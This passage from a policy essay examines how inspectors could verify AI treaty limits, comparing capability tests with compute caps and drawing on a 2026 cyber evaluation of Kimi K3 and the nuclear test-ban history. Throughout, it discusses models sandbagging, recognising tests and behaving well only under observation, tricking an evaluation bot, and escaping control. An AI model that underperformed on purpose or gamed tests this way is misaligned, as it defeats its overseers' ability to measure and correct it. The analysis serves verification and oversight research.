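He has in mind an agreement to declare large training runs, under which inspectors would monitor chips. In that case the evidence (how much computing took place) differs from the secret (what it was for). The two are harder to separate in a capability test because the evidence is part of the secret. An inspector who learns that a rival's best model solves 19% of hacking tasks has learned something the inspector's own military would like to know.

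A trusted execution environment could take in the inspector's questions and the state's model, and output only whether the score exceeded the cap. But if the inspector could choose a new threshold each time, seven yes-or-no answers would be enough to find a score between 0 and 100 to the nearest point. The treaty would therefore have to fix the threshold and limit the number of tests.

A yes-or-no verdict alone is also poor evidence. Question-by-question results can reveal a strong model imitating a weak one, and full records can show whether the model cheated. An accused state would also want those records to challenge the marking. But the inspector learns more about the model from every detail that makes the verdict easier to trust, so negotiators would have to decide in advance which details to release and when. One option is to release only the verdict at first and open the records to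 a small joint panel if either side disputes it.

Training could also take place inside the protected environment. The inspector would send in demonstrations, the software would train the model on them and run the test, and the environment would then delete the altered copy. The inspector would never hold the weights. Scher and Thiergart think such arrangements may be possible, but warn that specifying which code to approve and what the inspector could see would be complicated. Good elicitation also requires testers to look at a failure, guess at the cause and try something else, and two governments cannot approve every step in advance.

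Scher and Thiergart suggest giving the exploratory work to an "evaluations bot", an AI system that both sides build and trust. It could study and train the model freely and report only its conclusion. They rate this kind of AI-assisted checking as medium in feasibility and one to four years away. They also note that a system capable enough for the job may not be trustworthy. The inspected state would also have a strong incentive to look for inputs that trick the bot into a favourable verdict.

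### How governments test foreign models now

Governments already test models from other countries without a treaty. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports their tests of how well the model could attack computers.

They used ExploitBench, a public benchmark built from 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2, which was the best open model for this kind of work in June, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the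 leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

This is useful evidence for a first look at a new model, and the agencies disclose its limits. They ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted, and Kimi K3's overall rating is less certain than the others because it comes from ExploitBench alone. One success in ten attempts is also compatible with a true success rate from about 0.3% to 45%. If a treaty banned models that could complete the attack more than a quarter of the time, this result would not be enough to determine whether Kimi K3 complied.

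The agencies tested the American models with their safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so the comparison is probably fair in that respect. Moonshot was promoting a new product and had no obvious motive to hide a stronger version, but it would have had a motive under a capability cap.

At the time, Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, and UK AISI intended to test the model on the same basis as other open models once the weights were public. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released the weights under a licence that lets others run the model on their own computers.

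Publishing a model's weights removes most of the difficulties described so far. Trask and colleagues call private testing of such models trivial, because the tester can download the file. The developer never sees the questions. Inspectors can train the model, add noise to it or examine its internal workings for as long as they like, and a second government can repeat the test on an identical copy. The table compares this with what inspectors could do with other models.

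| | Published weights | Closed, sold as a service | Declared, internal use only | Undeclared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test on the inspector's own computers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Repeat the test as an ordinary customer | If someone offers the service | Yes | No | No |
| Train the model to draw out ability | Yes | With the owner's permission | With the owner's permission | No |
| Match the tested model to the one in use | If the owner gives access | If the owner gives access | If the owner gives access | No |

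A treaty could not rely on published weights alone, because a developer may publish one version and run a better one on its own servers. So even the first column depends on the owner in the last row. Access would also be unequal. American and British agencies can download leading Chinese models, but the best American models are closed, so China would have to test them through a public service with the safeguards on, or ask for access. Requiring every state to publish its models would also make them available to criminals.

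### Access and evidence

By September 2026, key AI companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure the results are useful. The distinction between access and evidence matters even more in a treaty, because a state could admit inspectors to every building and still show them nothing that would convince a third country.

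The two tests from the summer of 2026 illustrate the difference. AVERI had unusually good access to Gemini, but MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that its report to Google was confidential and that nobody published a safety score. The pilot achieved its aim of trying out the method, but people outside the project learned nothing about how safe the model was. The agencies that tested Kimi K3 had a simpler arrangement, but they published the scores, the number of attempts and the token limit, and other testers can check those results against the released weights.

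Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a related complaint about the current enthusiasm for outside auditors. Companies do not usually make structured claims about risk that an auditor could show to be true or false, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A capability cap helps with the first problem because it gives inspectors a claim they can test, such as "This model solves fewer than 20% of these tasks with this budget." For inspectors' access to produce evidence about that claim, the treaty should specify beforehand what result would count as a breach, who may see the records and how the other side can repeat the test. Without such rules, a state could give inspectors extensive access and later dispute what they found.

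### The model nobody declares

All these methods apply only to models that the state has declared. A trillion weights at one byte each fit on a single large hard drive, so inspectors can't find an undeclared model by searching buildings. A trusted execution environment can prove what ran on one machine at one time, but not what ran on other machines or on the same machine the night before.

A treaty could narrow the gap by requiring every large model to run inside trusted execution environments that accept only models an inspector has certified. Scher and Thiergart mention a similar rule for deployed models. Such a rule would catch a state that swapped models on chips the treaty covered. A state could still use chips it had not declared, so the guarantee would depend on how accurately the world's AI chips had been counted.

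The word "deployed" also leaves out models that are used internally but not released. Apollo Research points out that developers often use a model internally long before they release it, and that some of the most severe risks may arise in that period. A state that wanted a powerful model for its own hackers or researchers would not need to release it at all. Scher and Thiergart expect that intelligence agencies could notice many uses of a powerful model in the economy or the armed forces, but that AI development and hacking would be harder to detect. Those are two of the abilities a capability cap would be most likely to cover.

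## What an inspector could still rely on

A test cannot measure a model that a state keeps hidden, but the test result should still change an inspector's estimate of whether the state is complying. The size of that change should depend on how often compliant states pass and how often violators do. Nobody has measured either rate for a treaty, so the figures that follow are illustrative.

### What a pass is worth

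Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has broken its capability cap, and the state passes a test if its model scores below the cap. The test is fairly weak, so 95% of compliant states pass, but so do 60% of violators, because some models underperform on purpose and some tests end too early. In 100 such inspections, 20 states would be violators. Twelve of them would pass, along with 76 of the 80 compliant states, so a pass would lower the inspector's estimate by only six percentage points, to about 14% (12 in 88). Eight violators and four compliant states would fail, so a failure would raise the estimate by 47 points, to 67% (8 in 12).

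The table gives the results for better tests, starting from the same 20%.

| Test | Compliant states that pass | Violators that pass | Chance of violation after a pass | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | 95% | 60% | 14% | 33% |
| Strong elicitation | 90% | 10% | 3% | 31% |
| Strong elicitation, but 30% of violators hide their model | 90% | 34% | 9% | 38% |
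| Perfect test, but 30% of violators hide their model | 100% | 30% | 7% | 0% |

Strong elicitation makes a pass much more reassuring, but it also doubles false alarms, from four to eight in 100 inspections, because training and extra attempts raise honest models' scores too. False alarms make up a larger share of all alarms when cheating is rare. If only 5% of states cheated, 68% of the alarms from the strong test would be false.

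The last two rows assume that a violator with a hidden model submits a legal one for testing, which passes as often as a compliant state's would. Replacing the strong test with a perfect one therefore lowers the chance of violation only from 9% to 7%. To lower it further, inspectors need evidence about hidden models. Suppose whistleblowers or spies would expose half of the violators that pass the strong test, and would never accuse a compliant state. If they reported nothing, the chance of violation would fall from 9% to about 4.5%. Repeating the test would help much less, since whatever let a violator pass the first time would probably let it pass again.

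### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks the kinds of evidence by how little they require an inspector to trust the inspected party. The ranking does not account for whether the inspector can get the evidence.

| Evidence | Does the state have to cooperate? | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A score above the cap | Yes | Leaked answers, cheating or faulty marking |
| The inspector's own elicitation, with access to the weights | Yes | Wrong model, or too little effort |
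| Training records and the ability they imply | Yes | False records, or poor predictions from true ones |
| Signs of use in the economy | Mostly no | The state keeps the model for itself |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | For interviews | Few insiders, or loyal and frightened ones |
| Scores that the state reports | Yes | The state chose what to report |

A score above the cap is the strongest evidence. It is close to an admission, because the state had every reason to prevent it. Elicitation by the inspector is the next strongest, because the state no longer controls how hard the testers try to draw out the model's abilities. Both require access that a state can refuse, so negotiators would have to write that access into the treaty and treat a refusal as a breach.

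Training records can help an inspector judge whether a low score is plausible. If older models trained with similar data and computing power solved 40% of the hacking tasks, a new one that solves 12% needs explaining. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests that developers keep meeting notes, code changes and logs of computer use, and that inspectors compare them with the products the developer releases. Keeping these records in a ledger that developers sign cryptographically as they go would make them harder to alter later. But even accurate records support only a rough prediction because, as Scher also notes, researchers have no strong basis for predicting a model's abilities from what went into it. Inspectors in the auditing game expected too much of an honest model and accused it of sandbagging.

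A strong model may also leave traces outside the laboratory. It might appear in a product, or a company might suddenly need fewer programmers. Financial intelligence can reveal who is renting chips or hiring researchers, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already collects scientific papers for a similar purpose. Inspectors could gather all of this evidence without the state's permission, but they would miss most models kept for internal use.

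Whistleblowers can expose a hidden project that no test would reach. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering are probably the most effective ways to find one. A treaty could include payments for whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher adds that an offer of asylum could cover the whistleblower's family.

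The method depends on how many accomplices a project has and how loyal they are (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025). If each of 1,000 insiders independently had a 0.1% chance of talking in a given year, the chance that at least one would talk would be 63%. With 20 insiders, it would be 2%. A secret project needs fewer people as AI systems take over more of the research, so this evidence will probably become weaker.

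Inspectors could interview staff at a facility, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows. Scher suggests adding lie detectors and treating a suspicious result only as a reason to look further. Scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable. Baker and colleagues note that third parties find evidence from spies hard to check, so it may convince only the government that collected it.

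Self-reported scores are the evidence an inspector could rely on least. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that self-reporting is no substitute for outside oversight. A treaty could require several employees from different divisions to sign each report, with criminal penalties for lying, but Scher expects this to fail against a highly competent adversary. Signed reports would still be useful, because a state caught lying could not explain it away as a disagreement about measurement.

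### What a compute cap asks an inspector to check

MIRI would rather limit capability than computing power, but its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that capability becomes known only after training, when it may be too late to contain the model. This objection would apply even to a perfect test. Daley similarly says that compute monitoring gives no warning if it detects a banned run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

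MIRI's agreement therefore bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, or a trillion trillion operations. A run of that size costs about a million dollars and uses a little less compute than it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Developers would have to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, get approval beforehand and accept monitoring. Further training of an existing model would be limited to 10²³ FLOP. Models that exist when the treaty starts would stay legal, even if their training exceeded the limit.

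Chips are easier to monitor than AI capabilities because few companies can make them. TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that three firms make the fast memory these chips need and only one makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Inspectors could track each new chip from the factory to a monitored building.

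Large groups of chips also use a lot of power and give off much heat. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searches satellite images for data centres. In its sample, it found every one above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also recommends satellite images as one of several layers of verification.

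Inside a declared data centre, inspectors can use compute accounting. The operator declares what every chip did and shows that too little chip time is left over for an illegal run. To check this, inspectors can confirm the total with power meters and rerun a sample of the declared work. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares hiding an unapproved run from on-site inspectors to taking off from an airport without air-traffic control noticing.

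That is too optimistic for a limit as low as MIRI's. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would take 730 days, or 11,680 chip-days, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A data centre with 5,000 H100s has about 1.8 million chip-days in a year, so an illegal run could take up only 0.6% of its annual capacity. Inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of what the chips did to rule one out.

### How a compute cap fails

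The same arithmetic shows how small a secret data centre could be. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four treaty proposals whose bans start between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. The table applies MIRI's rate to both ends of that range, assuming the chips lose no time to coordination.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days | 320 years | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container |
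| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Coolers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3.2 years | Large cooling plant, usually detectable |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 117 days | A very large site, difficult to conceal |

A compute cap has its own conflict between safety and verification, because a lower limit is safer but easier to break in secret. Breaking a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP takes a building that satellites would probably find, while the hardware needed to break a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP fits in a shipping container. MIRI admits that clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably, and says it put caution ahead of ease of monitoring when it set the limit.

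It is uncertain how many AI chips might already be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. They think investigators could trace much of the rest but might still leave about a million unaccounted for. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo is more confident. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he estimates that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that states could declare, and he expects that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

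These views conflict less than they seem to. One per cent of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000, which could together reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about two months if they were as fast as H100s. Kokotajlo's plan slows development without stopping it, so a secret project would have to overtake rivals that were still making progress. MIRI's ban would stop everyone else, so even a slow secret project could eventually get ahead.

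A cheater can also divide a training run among several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that data centres with about 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run, so a treaty cannot simply exempt small data centres. To be safe, Harack and colleagues assume that splitting a run this way will work with little loss of efficiency. One remedy is to restrict the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside, fast enough to send answers to users but too slow for joint training with other groups.

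Better training methods are a more lasting problem. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, it will fall a hundredfold in a little over four years. A training run of 10²² FLOP would then match a run of 10²⁴ FLOP today, and 16 H100s could finish it in about a week. MIRI thinks the computation needed has recently been falling faster than threefold a year.

Its agreement would therefore also ban much AI research, but Scher cites a study of two leading models in which about half of the new methods had needed fewer than eight H100s to develop. Experiments that small are practically impossible to detect. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, however, so a cheater would eventually need more chips, which offers some protection. Inspectors could also check that approved training runs use only methods that existed before the treaty.

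Finally, a model can improve without new training, as leading models did in AISI's hacking tests when testers allowed more tokens. A limit on training would not prevent these gains, so models that were legal when the treaty began would keep improving, but capability tests could at least measure by how much.

Compute caps limit the size of a training run and capability caps limit a model's test score, but neither measures danger directly. Baker and colleagues note that even if inspectors could prove that a developer had stayed under either cap, someone would still have to show that the cap reduced the risk. Compute caps let inspectors act earlier, before a model exists, and make hidden models easier to find, because inspectors can look for the chips. Capability caps work better when methods improve or users use more computation on each task.

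### Using tests to decide where to look

Capability tests could therefore have a smaller role, as a check on compliance with a compute treaty. Scher suggests that outside bodies test models for "unexplained capability gains". If a treaty has frozen both computing power and research, models should not improve much, so a clear improvement suggests someone has broken one of the rules. Scher would use such a result only to justify further investigation.

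Suppose models trained just below the limit have always solved between 15% and 25% of a set of hacking tasks, and a state's new model solves 45%. The treaty could then entitle inspectors to see the training records, question the engineers and rerun part of the training. If they found an innocent explanation, such as leaked questions or a better scaffold, the inquiry would end. The state would lose some privacy in a false alarm, but it would not have been accused of breaking the treaty.

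States might still sandbag to avoid even this. The trigger would work best on models that companies sell, because a company that hides a model's ability from inspectors also has to hide it from customers. It would be much less effective for a model that a government keeps for itself.

Tests could also show when the compute limit is out of date. Every year, inspectors could train a new model at the limit, using the best published methods, and compare its score with those of earlier years. Each run would be affordable, at about a million dollars, and the inspected party would have no control over the result. If the score rose from 20% to 35% in two years, the limit would have to come down. The inspectors' model would not reflect secret improvements in training, so a cheater might do better than its score suggests.

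Some forecasters and forum writers have proposed similar combinations. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines slowing AI by when developers build models above a given capability level. *5 Plan A scenarios*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that chip monitoring with capability red lines as a trigger, backed by the threat of sabotage, might be enough. Both use capability to set the threshold, but the LessWrong post relies on chip monitoring for detection.

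### The dispute over muffled explosions

Test-ban negotiators faced a similar problem in 1959. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, a research institute that advised the US government, argued that a state could muffle a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a huge underground cavity. The rock would spring back instead of breaking, so the seismic signal might be up to 300 times weaker. A RAND memorandum, *Concealment of Underground Explosions*, calculated that a 20-kiloton bomb (about the size of the Nagasaki bomb) could go off undetected in a cavity no larger than some that already existed.

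Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, describe what followed. A panel of American scientists thought a tenfold reduction was more likely. Soviet negotiators were outraged, and asked why a country that wanted a treaty was spending money on ways to evade it. They later accepted the theory but said nobody had shown it would work in practice.

American experts also overestimated how many earthquakes could be mistaken for nuclear tests. The air force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress in 1959 that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero.

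Better measurements did affect the negotiations. As estimates of the number of Soviet earthquakes fell, the United States reduced its demand from 20 inspections a year in 1961 to between 8 and 10 in late 1962. But the Soviet Union offered only two or three, and Richards and Zavales doubt that the Senate would have approved a full ban even if the two sides had agreed on a number. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, but the superpowers were already testing underground. Six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground explosions in the three decades after the talks failed.

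Experiments showed that muffling was possible but difficult. In 1966 the United States set off a very small bomb (0.38 kilotons) in a cavity, which made its signal about 70 times weaker. Ten years later, the Soviet Union tried an explosion of 8 to 10 kilotons in a cavity 74 metres across, and the signal was only 12 to 15 times weaker. Stations as far away as Canada recorded it. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) found that experts still held strong views on both sides 50 years after Latter's proposal.

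They could keep disagreeing because they also disputed how small an explosion mattered. According to a Federation of American Scientists newsletter, the official American goal in 1999 was to identify secret explosions of about a few kilotons. By that standard, verification might be good enough. *Seismic verification of underground explosions* calls a verifiable total ban a contradiction in terms, because no technology can rule out very small explosions. *False and Misleading Claims About Verification During the Senate Debate* (Sykes 2000) reports that senators repeatedly cited poor verification when they debated the later comprehensive treaty.

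A similar argument about AI would begin with each government's suspicion of the other. If 30% of violators hide their models, an official who put the chance of cheating at 5% before the strong test from the first table would put it at 2% after a pass. One who began at 50% would still put it at 27%. The two officials could agree on every fact about the test and still disagree about whether to ratify the treaty. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, concludes that evidence narrows the range of reasonable answers, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

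The analogy is weaker in other ways too. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground in other countries, but running a model sends out no such signal. A state that wanted to muffle a bomb could not easily practise. The National Research Council notes that it would have to rely on very little data, and each large trial might give it away. A state that wants to cheat on a capability test can practise by running the test many times in private.

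Seismologists had two decades to develop the monitoring system for the later treaty, and the physics of explosions didn't change in that time, whereas AI testers have to measure something that changes every few months. A single small nuclear test also rarely changes the balance of power, but Daley warns that a large enough lead in AI might last. If so, a government would have much more reason to insist on near certainty.

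### How much work to give the tests

Supporters of capability caps could take encouragement from this history. The negotiators of 1963 held out for better verification, and nuclear testing continued for decades. A cap that inspectors can enforce only imperfectly might still deter most cheating, since the strong test catches 90% of the violators who submit their real model.

But violators can choose whether to submit their best model. The 30% in the calculation would not stay at 30%, because a better test gives a violator more reason to hide that model. If every violator did, a state that passed would have a 20% chance of being a violator, the same as before the test. Strong tests deter cheating only if hiding a model is difficult or risky, which depends mostly on how well inspectors can track chips and how likely insiders are to talk. This is the best argument for using capability tests as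 a supplement to compute limits instead of as the main evidence.

Tests can't establish an upper limit on what a model can do, but they can still trigger inspections, because a trigger relies on high scores. Scher also sees a use for low scores. One mechanism he lists would require new models to score below a threshold on tests of AI research and would limit computer code to 5% of their training data. A cheater would then have to both deceive the testers and falsify the data records.

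The critics have a stronger case if a low score would excuse a state from other checks, because a government could gain access to more chips or avoid an inspection by making its model look weak. Tests are much safer in a treaty that allows high scores to increase scrutiny but never reduces it because of a low score.

Compute limits have critics too. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that experts disagree about whether states could use verification hardware on each other. Optimists expect it to take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think it is impossible. If the pessimists are right, governments would have to rely more on tests and informants, however weak they are.

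### Whether capability is still easier to verify than alignment

Most of the problems with capability scores also affect alignment tests. The inspector still needs the right model, scenarios the model has not seen and sound marking. A model that recognises a test can behave well only during the test, just as a sandbagging model can deliberately answer badly. A further difficulty is that the inspector must use alignment tests to predict what a model would choose to do in situations nobody can safely stage, such as a real opportunity to take control of a data centre.

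Suppose that 95% of aligned models pass an alignment test, and that 90% of misaligned models also pass because they usually recognise the test. A pass would then lower the chance of misalignment only from 20% to 19%. Inspectors can improve on a weak result in a capability test by training the model and allowing more attempts, but, as Hubinger pointed out, training does not help with an alignment test.

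Looking inside the model does not yet solve this. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers current methods inadequate for proving to another party how an advanced model works internally. Scher and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in unfamiliar conditions. They also do not expect an international standards body to know how to align advanced AI, which is one reason they propose a halt instead of a system for certifying safe models.

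Rivals might share methods and evidence about alignment more willingly than about capability. A government may benefit from secretly having a very capable model, but a misaligned model puts the government itself in danger, so it has good reason to want an honest test. It might still keep a model it had doubts about if it thought a rival was catching up. Scher and Thiergart think that with a few years' work, developers could probably train present models to follow agreed principles, such as refusing to help break a treaty, but they expect this to be far harder with more advanced systems.

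Capability is still easier to verify than alignment, but mainly when inspectors need to show that a model can do something. A capability cap requires them to show that a model lacks an ability. If the model can recognise a test and fail it on purpose, a low score may not reflect what it can do, and inspectors need some of the same knowledge about its aims that an alignment test would require.
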